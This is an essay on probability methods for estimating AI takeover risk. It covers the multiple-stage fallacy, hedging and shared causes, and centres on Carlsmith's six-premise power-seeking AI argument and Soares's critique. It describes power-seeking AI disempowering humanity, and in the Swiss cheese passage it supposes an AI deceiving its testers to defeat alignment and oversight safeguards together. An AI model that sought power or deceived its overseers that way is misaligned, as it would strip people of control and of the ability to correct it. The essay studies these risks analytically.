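# The Multiple-Stage Fallacy and the Conjunction Fallacy in Estimates of AI Takeover

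## How a staged estimate works and why it is accused of running low

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, and humans cannot reverse it. It has never happened, so forecasters have no past cases from which to calculate a rate and must estimate its probability by judgment. There are two common ways to do this. In a direct estimate, a forecaster gives a single probability, such as 10%, for the whole outcome. In a staged estimate, the forecaster splits the outcome into stages (events or premises that all have to come true), gives each stage a probability, and multiplies the probabilities together.

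Critics say that staged estimates come out too low, and they call this error the multiple-stage fallacy. Psychologists have described an opposite error, the conjunction fallacy, which makes estimates too high. Working out which of the two had more influence on a figure such as "5% by 2070" first requires some arithmetic.

### The chain rule

A commuter who changes trains gets to work on time if the first train and the connecting train are both punctual. That condition is a conjunction, which is true only if all of its parts are true. She also gets there on time if a colleague drives her, and "by train or by car" is a disjunction, which is true if at least one of its parts is true. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing assuming that another has happened, such as the chance that the connecting train is punctual given that the first one was.

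Suppose the first train is on time on 80% of mornings and the connecting train on 75%. Multiplying these gives a 60% chance that both are on time, which is too low if snow and signal faults delay both lines. On mornings when the first train is on time, the weather is probably fine, so the connecting train might be on time 85% of the time. The chance that both are on time would then be 80% × 85%, or 68%.

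The general formula is the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The multiplication rule is a theorem and extends to any number of stages. By definition, P(B given A) is P(A and B) divided by P(A), so multiplying it by P(A) gives P(A and B), and the same step brings in C. Since multiplying is the right operation, a bad answer must come from the inputs, the list of stages, or what people take the product to mean. The commuter who uses 75% where she needs 85% has a bad input. If she adds "the station escalator is working" as a stage, she has a bad list, because she could take the stairs. And if she reads 68% as her total chance of getting to work on time, she leaves out the chance of getting a ride from the colleague with the car.

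### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made a much-discussed staged estimate of AI takeover. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) estimates the probability that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe is, loosely, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to humanity. The paper considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power (scientific research, strategy, engineering, persuasion), make and carry out plans, and model with reasonable accuracy what gaining power would get them. The argument has six premises, and each probability below is conditional on all the earlier premises being true. The last column gives the running product.

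| Premise, by 2070 | Probability given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Building systems that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with damage of, say, more than $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
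| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%, though in a May 2022 note he raised his overall estimate to above 10%. The takeover is complete at premise 5. Premise 6 is a judgment about how bad the takeover would be, and at 95% it barely lowers the final probability.

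Carlsmith's 40% for premise 5 is his probability that AI disempowers humanity in a world where people have already built these systems, found them hard to make safe, deployed them anyway and suffered a trillion dollars of damage. His probability of disempowerment as seen from 2021 is a separate figure. He expects a good number of "warning shots", smaller early failures that put people on their guard, so in a world that has reached premise 5, the warnings were not enough. He still stops at 40% because a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of the end of human control. A reader who forgot the condition and used a present-day figure of 10% for premise 5 would lower the product to 1.3% by counting the same doubts twice, in the early premises and again in premise 5.

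Carlsmith treats all of this as tentative. He got about 1% when he used low-end guesses for every premise and about 40% when he used high-end guesses. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

### Trump's six stages

The charge that such estimates run low predates Carlsmith's report and comes from American politics. In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, published "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", about Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican presidential nomination. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a page on Arbital, a reference site for mathematics and AI alignment, lists the stages as the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation, and the endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances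 gives 1 in 64, which he reported as 2%.

By March 2016 Trump had come through the first four stages. With two stages left at 50% each, his chance should have been 25% at most. Arbital puts the prediction markets, where people bet money on outcomes, at 75% in late March. That figure is probably from a little earlier in the month, because Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI-risk researcher, gave 74% in the Facebook post where he named the fallacy, and a published reply to that post is dated 17 March. The odds later fell. Political Wire's *Trump Has to Win on First Ballot* (2016) quotes Silver as saying that they were about 70% on the betting exchange Betfair after Trump won Arizona, and 56% by 1 April. Even 56% is more than twice the 25% implied by the staged estimate.

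One can defend the 2% while faulting the 25%. In August 2015 plenty of well-informed people thought Trump would fade, so a low estimate was reasonable. But the estimates for the late stages should assume that he has already survived months of scrutiny and outlasted most of his rivals, and that the August reasons for doubt have mostly turned out wrong. Yudkowsky guesses that Silver pictured the Trump of August trying to collect delegates in the spring, without considering what he himself would believe about Trump by then.

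If Trump has a 40% chance at each of the first four stages and a 75% chance of passing the last two together, the product is 1.9%, about the same as the original estimate despite quite different stage probabilities. If the first four stay at 50% and only the last two are corrected, the product is 4.7%, three times the original.

Silver's estimate can also be checked without hindsight. *A Lesson in the Errors of Statistical Thinking*, from the New England Complex Systems Institute (NECSI), likens his scheme to winning six coin tosses in a row, faults its assumption that the stages are independent, and adds that every candidate faces difficulties. About sixteen people were running. If each had to win six tosses, their chances would add up to only 16 in 64, or one quarter, when they should add up to one because somebody had to be nominated. An even split would have given each candidate about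 6%, so the six tosses gave Trump, who led the polls, a quarter of an even share.

In a May 2016 post-mortem, Silver wrote "We made a big mistake", meaning that he had not based his early odds on a statistical model. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes him calling them "educated guesses". *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016) explains that Silver thought the history too thin to support a model, since the present nomination process dates only from 1972. Silver also said he had over-learned a lesson from four years earlier, when he scolded experts for writing off another outsider, Herman Cain, who dropped out a month later. The MetaFilter thread *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016) quotes his revised view that 2% or 5% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate". To reach that range with a combined 75% for the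 last two stages, he would have needed between 60% and 67% at each of the first four.

Sam Wang, who runs the rival forecasting site Princeton Election Consortium, criticized the revision in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (2016). He suspected that Silver would not have revised the figure if Trump had lost, and thought the new figure was high enough to reduce the embarrassment and low enough to stay credible.

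The episode proves less than its fame suggests. A forecaster who gives 2% to many events should see some of them happen, so Trump's win alone doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. Silver doesn't blame the multiplication in any of the five points that Business Insider lists from his post-mortem, and he may have already been sure Trump would lose and used the stages only to express that belief. He had also stopped treating each stage as a coin toss well before spring. Morris reports that he was at 12 or 13% in early January, when nobody had voted and four tosses would have given 6%. The episode still shows a gap between the 25% that the stages implied for March and the 56 to 75% at which people were actually betting, and that gap would have existed even if Trump had gone on to lose the convention.

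### The charge

Yudkowsky's complaint is that one can do this to almost any proposition, including things that go on to happen: list enough stages, give each a cautious number, and a small answer comes out. The Arbital page names these faults:

- Forecasters use each stage's probability as it looks from today, or they do try to suppose that the earlier stages have happened but change their minds far less than they would on actually watching it happen.
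- There may be more than one way to reach a stage, so that not everything on the list has to occur.
- People lean towards the middle of the scale when they assign probabilities, so a long enough list drives the product for anything towards zero.
- A sceptic with a motive will be tempted to list more stages.

Yudkowsky thinks the lean towards middling probabilities is worst among people who have read a lot about overconfidence. To match the March betting, someone had to give Trump roughly a 90% chance of collecting enough delegates and then 80% at the convention. Without a market price to cite, a person who says "90%" about politics sounds reckless, so a well-read person will lower the number. Omitted alternatives are harder to find in the Trump case. Arbital's example is that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a convention fight in the sixth. That looks more like a failure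 to condition on the earlier stage, since a candidate who already has a majority of delegates is almost certain to win the convention, so the sixth stage deserved a probability near 100%. Yudkowsky's original post did not count alternatives as critical to Silver's error.

Every item on the list concerns what the forecaster puts in or leaves out, and a careful forecaster could in principle fix each one. Yudkowsky goes further and concludes that staged estimation is "a doomed methodology" that people should not use at all. His other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (jefftk, 2016) granted that people can mislead themselves with staged estimates but defended the approach as generally good.

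Carlsmith knew of the dispute when he wrote, and he concedes a good deal to the critics. He lists three worries about his own six premises: people find it hard to imagine updating on the earlier ones, a general reluctance to give very high probabilities lowers the total as premises are added, and the conclusion could be true even if some premises are false. He accepts the last outright, since somebody might, for instance, build these systems out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. He therefore treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound on the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, and says he would add perhaps a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit his premises.

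He does not accept that any of this favours direct estimates. A bias in one method is no evidence that another is better, and a forecaster who goes straight to the conclusion, or reduces the argument to two or three premises, can lose sight of how many separate things have to go wrong. Some outcomes do need many conditions. This seems right, and it means that naming the fallacy cannot settle the charge against staged estimates, which depends on how large the faults are in a given estimate and what errors the alternative would have introduced.

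The alternative has a well-known failing of its own, the conjunction fallacy, which is the error of judging "A and B" more probable than B alone. "A and B" cannot be more probable, because B is true in every case where both are true. Psychologists usually illustrate the fallacy with the Linda problem, a question about a fictional woman's job and politics. The worry about AI is that a detailed story of takeover may likewise seem more probable than the plainer claim it entails. Yudkowsky at first called his target the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy" because people split an event into stages and then cite the conjunction fallacy as their reason for giving it a low probability.

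## Hedging each stage towards the middle

Yudkowsky complained that people lean towards middling probabilities. This is a form of hedging, whether it comes from real doubt or from a wish to look uncertain. It does little harm on a single question, where a forecaster who says 80% when she thinks a stage is 95% likely is off by 15 points. If she does this at each of six stages and multiplies the results, she gets 26% instead of 74%.

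### The 1 in 2^n rule

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, turned this into a rule of thumb in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* He argues that people who try to look "reasonably uncertain" about each of n stages will end up near 1 in 2^n, whatever the event. A reasonably uncertain answer to a yes-or-no question is around 50%, so each stage halves the overall probability. Six stages give 1 in 64, or 1.6%, as they did for Silver, and three give 1 in 8, or 12.5%.

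Carlsmith used lists of both lengths, with six premises in his main text and three in an appendix, and both come to about 5%. Soares notes that 5% lies between 1.6% and 12.5%, close to their geometric mean of 4.4% (the square root of their product). He worries that Carlsmith's probabilities are "mostly an exercise in deploying the multi-stage fallacy."

The match is weaker evidence than it looks. Under the rule, the three-premise total should be eight times the six-premise total, but Carlsmith got roughly the same answer from both. His six-premise total is three times what the rule predicts, and his three-premise total is less than half of what it predicts. However, he may have picked the three-premise numbers to agree with a total he already had, so the agreement between the two totals doesn't rule out hedging either.

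The rule is more useful as a warning about how high each stage's probability must be. A forecaster with six stages must give them 89% each on average to reach a 50% chance overall, and more than 98% each to reach 90%. If she never goes above 90% at any stage, her total cannot exceed 53%, however good the evidence is.

Carlsmith's appendix also reframes the argument in terms of survival, which requires at least one premise to be false. Soares replies that hedging distorts this version just as much. If a forecaster hedges by giving each of six ways to survive a 50% chance of failing, all six fail 1 time in 64, so the chance of survival comes out at 63 in 64. With three ways, it is 7 in 8. Carlsmith answers that he wrote this version with a different bias in mind, the feeling that it is virtuous to be sceptical and to give any claim a low probability.

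### When hedging raises the total

The criticism of staged estimates assumes that the true probability of each stage is high. The table shows how hedging changes a six-stage product when these probabilities are high and when they are not.

| True conditional probability of each stage | Probability the forecaster states | True product | Stated product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 74% | 74% |
| 95% | 80% | 74% | 26% |
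| 95% | 50% | 74% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 35% | 0.0064% | 0.18% |

In the last row, the forecaster hedges by the same 15 points as in the second, and her answer is nearly thirty times too high. Someone who hedges like this on each step of a far-fetched story will overrate the story as a whole.

Hedging also changes low probabilities by a larger proportion than high ones. Moving a stage from 95% to 80% cuts it by about a sixth, while moving one from 20% to 35% raises it by three quarters. Suppose five stages deserve 95% and one deserves 20%, and a forecaster moves all six 15 points towards the middle. Her total falls from 15% to 11%. With four stages at 95% and two at 20%, it rises from 3.3% to 5.0%. Since two improbable stages out of six are enough to make hedging raise the total, a critic who says that hedging made an estimate too low has to argue that nearly all of its stages are probable. Whether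 they are is most of what the two sides disagree about in the case of AI takeover.

### Evidence that judgments lean towards the middle

People can do this without any wish to seem modest. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, explain it as a result of random error in memory. In their model, a person judges how often it rains by recalling past days and counting the rainy ones, and she misreads each day with a small probability d. If the true share of rainy days is P, she correctly counts P(1 − d) of all days as rainy and wrongly counts a further (1 − P)d. Her average estimate is the sum:

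P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d = P + d − 2dP

A true probability of 50% stays at 50%, and every other probability moves towards it. With d at 0.25, the value in Costello and Watts's simulations, a true 20% becomes 35% and a true 95% becomes 72.5%. The estimates for six stages with a true probability of 95% each would then multiply to about 15%, if the errors at different stages are independent.

The same noise distorts a direct estimate only once. A true probability of 74% would come out at 62%, much closer than the staged estimate of 15%. But the direct estimate is worse when the stages are improbable. If six stages each have a true probability of 20%, the outcome's true probability is 1 in 15,625, or about 0.006%. The staged estimate would be 0.18% and the direct estimate 25%. The sizes of these errors are only illustrative, because the d of 0.25 is a simulation setting and not a measured error rate.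 Still, a forecaster who gives up stages to escape hedging will overrate improbable outcomes, and by a lot if her judgment is this noisy.

Costello and Watts tested the model with questions about Irish weather. In the first experiment, 83 people estimated probabilities for 12 pairs of conditions, such as cloudy and cold. For each pair, they estimated the chance of each condition, of both together and of at least one. By the rules of probability, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) equals zero. The noise adds d to each term, but this should cancel out because two terms are added and two are subtracted. Across 996 sets of answers, the expression averaged 0.66 on a 100-point scale.

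The second experiment, with 66 students and 9 pairs, included sums in which one or two d's should be left over. As the model predicted, the sums with one leftover d all had about the same average, and the sums with two had about double that. But two sums that should each have averaged zero came out at −3.9 and +3.8, and the researchers got −0.01 only by pooling them.

This is decent evidence that noise pulls everyday judgments towards the middle. It applies less well to AI takeover, because nobody can judge the probability of takeover by counting remembered cases. Costello and Watts also limit their model to simple probabilities, but almost all the probabilities in a staged estimate are conditional.

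Correcting a published estimate for this lean is also difficult. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) reanalysed three studies and found that the same answers could look too cautious or too bold, depending on the analysis. Random error makes answers look too cautious when researchers start from the true probabilities and ask what people said, and overconfident when they start from what people said and ask how often they were right.

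Suppose ten events each have a true probability of 90% and another ten each have 70%. A forecaster says 90% for five of the first ten and 70% for the other five, so her average for that group is 80%, which is too low. For the second ten, she says 90% for five and 50% for five. She has said 90% for ten events in total, but half of them had a true probability of 70%, so on average only eight of the ten will happen and her 90% forecasts are too high.

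A reader of Carlsmith's report has his stated probabilities and wants to infer the true ones. If Carlsmith's errors are mostly random, the reader should lower the 80% a little, which lowers the product further. Raising it makes sense only if Carlsmith shades his estimates towards the middle on every question. Soares suspects this kind of bias, but we can't tell from the experiments whether Carlsmith has it.

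### Partition dependence

People who know little about a question tend to start by giving each possibility they have in mind the same probability. Psychologists call this partition dependence, because the starting point depends on how the question divides up the possibilities. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, compared two wordings of one question. "Will Sunday be hotter than any other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, yes and no, and a starting point of 1/2. "Will the hottest day of the week be Sunday?" suggests seven days and a starting point of 1/7. They put this and two similar questions to 94 people. With the second wording, 49% of answers matched the equal probability for the longer list (1/7 for the Sunday question), compared with 19% with the first.

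The pull persisted when people had some relevant knowledge. Participants who had read part of a recommendation letter for a job applicant gave her a median 40% chance when the wording suggested two outcomes, and 23% when it suggested a field of applicants.

These samples were small, and a larger replication found weaker effects. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, gave the questions to 603 Americans online. The average answer for Sunday was 32% with the two-way wording and 27% with the seven-way wording, and for the job applicant it was 60% against 48%. On a third question, whether the warmest day would fall on a weekday, an even split over the longer list gives 5/7, and that list raised the average from 57% to 67%. A question about the stock market showed no reliable difference, and neither did a choice between a sure $10 and a bet on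 a stock. The replication was mostly successful according to Ding and Feldman, but FORRT's catalogue entry for the original study, *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, lists it as mixed.

Fox and Levav (2004), in *Partition-Edit-Count*, studied conditional probabilities, which staged estimates also use, and found that small changes in wording, and in how the questions grouped events, changed people's answers. In the two studies in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, people gave a lower and an upper probability, and both still depended on the partition. Any bias in Carlsmith's central guesses may therefore also affect his low-end and high-end ones. Experienced people can be affected too. Ding and Feldman cite a related experiment in which experienced human resources staff chose job candidates who varied more on whichever attribute the experimenters had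 used to group them. They also cite follow-up work by Fox and Clemen (2005) on expertise and confidence.

A stage is a yes-or-no question, so its starting point is 1/2, and six stages at 1/2 multiply to 1 in 64. Soares's rule therefore holds even for forecasters who don't care about their image, provided they know little and start from even odds. In the Sunday question, the starting points were 36 points apart and the average answers were 5 points apart, so the answers moved about 15% as far as the starting points did. If 50% had the same pull on a stage whose correct probability was 95%, the forecaster would say 88%, and six such stages would multiply to 47% instead of 74%.

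A direct estimate has a starting point too, which depends on how the question is asked. "Will AI take over?" is also a yes-or-no question and suggests 50%, while a question that lists takeover as one of five possible futures suggests 20%. No format is neutral, so someone who gets 30% by direct judgment can't assume that her estimate is free of the influence she suspects in Carlsmith's 5%.

### How much of Carlsmith's 5% hedging can explain

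Hedging and the pull of even odds both move a number towards 50% but not past it, which limits how much they can have changed Carlsmith's estimate. He gave 40% to two of his six premises, on the difficulty of safe design and on full disempowerment. Hedging would have raised those two. Even if the other four all deserved 100% and he lowered them by hedging, the total should be at most 40% × 40%, or 16%.

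That is an extreme case. If he shrank all six numbers towards 50% in the same proportion, the effect is small. His 95% cannot have started above 100%, so he removed at most a tenth of each number's original distance from 50%. Undoing a full tenth gives a product of 5.6%.

Soares's own figure was 77% or more. Unhedging alone cannot raise 5% that high, so he has to hold that the two 40% estimates should be above 50%. Carlsmith describes the gap in much the same way in his replies, which appear alongside Soares's comments. He says he gives more weight than Soares to optimistic answers on a range of questions, such as how easy it is to make AI safe and how well institutions will react. He therefore has real doubt about many premises to which Soares gives more than 90%.

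### How many stages to list

Carlsmith still thinks forecasters should split some predictions into stages, even though every added stage is another opportunity to hedge. He thinks an argument has a "true conjunctiveness", the number of separate things it really requires, and that a good breakdown identifies that many and no more. His example is the prediction that next New Year's Day lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Anyone assessing this should split it up and multiply the probabilities. A very specific forecast of how some technology will develop over the next five years has the same structure, though less obviously.

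Carlsmith worries that direct estimates can hide how much a claim requires, and this can happen with everyday questions too. Asked whether a friend will finish next spring's marathon, someone might say 50% because he pictures a fit person who trains hard. Then he goes through the stages and gives 90% that she enters the ballot for places, 30% that she wins one, 80% that she avoids injury and 95% that she finishes, which multiply to 21%. He had forgotten the ballot when he made his first estimate, and thinking longer about her fitness would not have reminded him of it.

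For AI takeover, Carlsmith considers three stages close to the minimum: advanced AI arrives by 2070, making it safe is a real problem, and humanity fails to solve that problem and dies. He thinks reasonable people can have largely separate doubts about each of these stages, and about each of his own six premises. He says some of those premises, such as the trillion dollars of damage, are part of almost any story in which AI causes a catastrophe.

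This answers the suspicion that Carlsmith padded the list, at least for the three-premise version, and it is a good reason not to ban splitting an argument into stages. Soares accepts that some arguments are conjunctive. But Carlsmith offers no procedure for counting an argument's real requirements, and says that counting them takes "discriminating taste". That is awkward when people with different views of AI risk have different tastes.

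Soares suggests a more definite check, which is that a forecaster's conditional probabilities should be extreme enough that splitting the stages further wouldn't lower her total. If she gives a stage 40% and someone divides it in two, her numbers for the halves must multiply to 40%, as 80% and 50% do. If she says 70% and 45%, her estimate for the stage falls to about 32%, though she has learned nothing new about AI. The check catches inconsistency between a long list of stages and a short one, but a forecaster can pass it by giving the same wrong total for both.

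Even when a forecaster lists the right stages, the probabilities assigned to them can be wrong. A cautious person who puts each of three necessary stages at 50% still gets 12.5% for takeover. Soares thinks a forecaster can avoid this only with considerable skill at giving extreme conditional probabilities where the evidence supports them, and he saw no sign of that skill in Carlsmith's report.

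## Stages that share a cause

Suppose a student you know nothing about has five exams, and half of all students pass each one. You would give her a 50% chance of passing the first. If she passes the first four, you would give her a better chance on the fifth, because she is probably a strong student. Her ability affects all five results, so each pass is evidence that she will pass the others, even though passing one exam doesn't make the next any easier.

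Ability is a shared cause here, meaning an underlying fact that makes several stages more likely. The stages of AI takeover could have several shared causes. For example, if companies are careless under commercial pressure, they are more likely to deploy unsafe systems and more likely to respond badly when those systems do damage. A forecaster who assumes that the first four stages happened should think careless companies more likely than she does today, and so should raise her estimate for the fifth. If she doesn't, the product of her estimates can be far too low, even if she hasn't hedged and each estimate is correct given what is known today.

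### Two kinds of world

Suppose a takeover needs five stages and the world is equally likely to be high-risk or low-risk. Each stage happens with probability 0.9 in a high-risk world and 0.1 in a low-risk world. Within either kind of world the stages are independent, so they are correlated only because they all depend on which kind of world it is.

Suppose a high-risk world and a low-risk world are equally likely, and each of five stages has a 90% probability in the first and 10% in the second, independently of the other stages in that world. Each stage then has an overall probability of 50%, and multiplying five of these gives 3.1%. But the probability that all five happen is 0.9⁵, or 59%, in the high-risk world and 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, in the low-risk one. The average of the two is 29.5%, more than nine times the first answer.

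The chain rule also gives 29.5% if the forecaster updates her odds that the world is high-risk after each stage happens. A stage is nine times as likely in a high-risk world as in a low-risk one, so the odds are 9 to 1 after one stage and 81 to 1 after two.

| Stage | Chance that the world is high-risk, given the earlier stages | Chance of this stage, given the earlier stages | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
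| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 82% | 41% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 89% | 36.5% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 90% | 32.8% |
| 5 | 99.98% | 90% | 29.5% |

Most of the increase comes right after the first stage. A forecaster who adjusts only half as far as she should would give 66% to the second stage and about 70% to each later one, for a product of 11%. Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know they should condition on the earlier stages make this kind of mistake, because an imagined surprise changes their minds less than a real one.

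### The general inequality

Let θ be the chance of success at each stage, which depends on the kind of world and which the forecaster doesn't know, and write E for the average over what she thinks possible. If the stages are independent once θ is fixed, the probability that all n of them happen is E[θⁿ]. Multiplying the separate averages gives (E[θ])ⁿ, which is never larger:

E[θⁿ] ≥ (E[θ])ⁿ

For two stages, the two sides differ by the variance of θ, a measure of how spread out its possible values are. In the two-worlds model, the sides are 0.41 and 0.25, so the variance is 0.16. For more stages, the result follows from Jensen's inequality, because the graph of θⁿ curves upwards and the average of two points on it lies above the curve.

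The inequality holds even if the stages have unequal chances, as long as a stronger shared cause makes no stage less likely. It gives the direction of the error but not its size, which depends on how much the possible worlds differ. In each row below, every stage taken alone has a probability of 50%.

| What the forecaster believes about θ | Probability of all five stages |
|---|---|
| It is exactly 50% | 3.1% |
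| It is 40% or 60%, equally likely | 4.4% |
| Every value from 0% to 100% is equally likely | 16.7% |
| It is 10% or 90%, equally likely | 29.5% |

If the probabilities in the two worlds are as close as 40% and 60%, a forecaster who ignores the shared cause underestimates the true figure by less than a third. A critic who blames a low estimate on shared causes therefore has to argue that the possible worlds are very different.

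Failures of different safeguards can also share a cause. *What are the odds?* (2025) discusses a "Swiss cheese" model of how humanity might survive advanced AI, in which each layer of protection has holes and disaster requires a path through every layer. One layer is alignment, in which AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity. Another is oversight, in which people can detect and disable systems that lack such goals. The protection depends on how reliable each layer is and whether the layers fail independently.

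If these two layers each fail 20% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail 4% of the time. But an AI that is good at deceiving its testers could get through both. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI is this good at deception, and that each layer fails 92% of the time if it is and 12% of the time if it isn't. Each layer still fails 20% of the time overall, but both now fail 9.8% of the time. Engineers call this a common-cause failure and allow for it in reactor safety studies.

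### The correlations among Carlsmith's reviewers

*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a LessWrong forum post, argues that shared causes are the main problem with staged estimates. They make the stages correlated, and the author thinks forecasters nearly always underestimate how strongly. The author also thinks other critics worry too much about routes to takeover that skip a stage. Carlsmith's first five premises can be true or false in 32 combinations, and the author sees little chance of catastrophe in the 31 where at least one is false. The author is 75% confident that the post is largely correct.

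People who reviewed Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy gave their own probabilities for his six premises. When these are converted to log-odds, a scale that spreads out probabilities near 0% and 100%, 13 of the 15 pairs of premises are positively correlated across the reviewers. If each pair had an independent 50% chance of a positive correlation, 13 or more would be positive only about 0.4% of the time.

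The author also suggests some reasons for the pattern. Someone who expects sudden jumps in many areas of life may expect AI to be hard to make safe (premise 3) and also expect it to gain power quickly (premise 5). Someone who thinks society gives in to strong incentives may expect companies to want these systems (premise 2) and to deploy them in situations where the systems seek power (premise 4).

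The author says the 0.4% deserves almost no trust. The correlations aren't independent, since each premise appears in five of them, and the author admits that they might have left the calculation out of the post if it had come out the other way. The sample is also only eleven people, because the author left out one of the twelve reviews that Open Philanthropy first published. With a sample that small, a single correlation has to be above about 0.6 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

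Soares's estimates are a particular problem because he gave only three probabilities, for the short version of the argument. To fill the six places, the author split one of Soares's 95% figures into two parts of 97.5% and the other into three of 98.3%. The parts of each figure are equal by construction, and such high values strongly influence the correlations on a log-odds scale.

A larger sample would still measure how reviewers' estimates correlate, not whether the stages themselves do. If a hundred people estimated the chance that a certain bridge in Peru will need repairs this year and the chance that a certain bank in Norway will fail, the pessimists would probably give higher numbers for both, even though the two events are unrelated. The correlations also don't show that any reviewer updated too little, because reviewers who all conditioned perfectly but started from different views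 of the world would produce the same pattern.

The pattern does matter to a reader who can't tell which reviewer to believe. Suppose she thinks a pessimist who gives 90% to each of five stages and an optimist who gives 10% are equally likely to be right. Which reviewer is right is then a cause that the stages share, so her probability for all five should be 29.5%, as in the two-worlds model. If she instead averages their answers at each stage before multiplying, she gets 3.1%.

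### Learning from an opponent who keeps being right

*Multiple stages of fallacy* puts more weight on a different argument. People usually estimate the risk of takeover because somebody else thinks it is high. Each stage that comes true is evidence for that other person's view of the world, even if the forecaster can't see where her own view went wrong. The paper compares her to a trader who bets against the market and loses money on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday. By Thursday he should be slower to bet against the market on Boeing, even if he had a separate reason for each trade and has learned nothing about aircraft.

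Suppose a sceptic gives each of five stages a 30% chance, her opponent gives each 90%, and the sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance that her opponent is right. She should then give the first stage 36%. Each stage is three times as likely on her opponent's view as on her own, so if the first three happen, the odds on her opponent's view move from 9 to 1 against to 3 to 1 in favour, and she should give the fourth stage 75%. Her probability for all five stages is 6.1%, about ten times the 0.6% she would get by giving every stage 36% and multiplying.

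Soares makes a similar point in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* He expects the future to surprise us. If the first one or two stages that somebody named in advance instead happen as predicted, he thinks that the method used to choose the stages probably had some merit, and that forecasters should be less uncertain about the later ones.

The more a sceptic and her opponent disagreed about whether a stage would happen, the more she should learn when it does. Many people who doubt that AI will take over still expect companies to build it and profit from it. Soares gives an 85% chance that dangerous AI arrives by 2070, and Carlsmith gives 65% to roughly the same claim, so its arrival would raise the odds that Soares is right rather than Carlsmith by a factor of only 1.3. The argument is stronger for Carlsmith's third premise, on the difficulty of safe design,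 because the two disagree much more about it.

The post also gives a mathematical version of the argument, using an idea from *Logical Induction* (2016). A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including ones that nobody has proved or refuted, and improves them as it runs. A simple program might print an endless list of statements, all consistent with the inductor's starting assumptions. If the inductor conditions on the first n being true, its probability for the next one approaches 100% as n grows, even if that statement looked unlikely by itself.

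The proof combines two theorems from the 2016 paper. The first shows that a logical inductor that conditions on extra statements is still a logical inductor, for a theory that has those statements as axioms. Everything on the list is provable in that theory. The second shows that logical inductors learn to trust a simple program that prints only provable statements, without waiting to check each one. In other words, an ideal reasoner who keeps supposing a source was right comes to trust it without knowing how it works.

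This result has little bearing on a list of six stages, because it describes only the long run, and a forecaster's trust can grow slowly. The forecaster in the table who starts by treating every value of θ as equally likely gives 50% to the first stage, 67% to the second and 86% to the sixth, and needs 98 successes in a row to reach 99%. Carlsmith's premises are also a short list written by one person, which is very different from the endless output of a program.

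The author concedes having seen no good evidence that staged estimates come out too low in practice, and notes that even very good forecasters use them by default. These arguments give a reason to expect forecasters to update too little between stages, but they don't show how often this happens or by how much.

### Making the shared cause a premise

A forecaster accused of this mistake can answer that her numbers already include the update. When Yudkowsky criticised his cryonics estimate, Kaufman replied that all his probabilities were conditional and that he hadn't made this clear enough. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post doubted that anyone could condition properly across about thirty events. On Kaufman's numbers, there was roughly a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, the commenter thought, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become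 a large and successful industry. Nine of the ten things that could go wrong with revival would then be less likely.

The published numbers make it hard to tell who is right in such a dispute. Carlsmith's probabilities don't climb from one premise to the next as they do in the two-worlds model, but his six premises are different claims, some harder to satisfy than others. His 40% for full disempowerment may already be much higher than it would have been if he had not assumed the earlier premises were true. If so, a reader who raises it again to allow for shared causes counts the same evidence twice.

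Carlsmith's own solution, in his replies to Soares's comments, is to make the shared cause a premise and give it a probability. His example is the possibility that Trump was a really effective campaigner. He adds that the estimate also has to cover the worlds where Trump wins without being one, so the total has two parts:

P(cause) × P(all stages given the cause) + P(no cause) × P(all stages given no cause)

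Suppose that in August 2015 a forecaster thought there was a 15% chance that Trump was an effective campaigner. She gave him an 85% chance of passing each of Silver's six stages if he was and 40% if he wasn't. His overall chance of passing all six would have been 6%. Once he had passed four stages, the same numbers would imply a 78% chance that he was an effective campaigner and a 60% chance that he would pass the last two. That 60% is within the range of the betting at the time. If she had instead used the weighted average of the two cases at each stage, she would have given him 47% each time and 1% overall.

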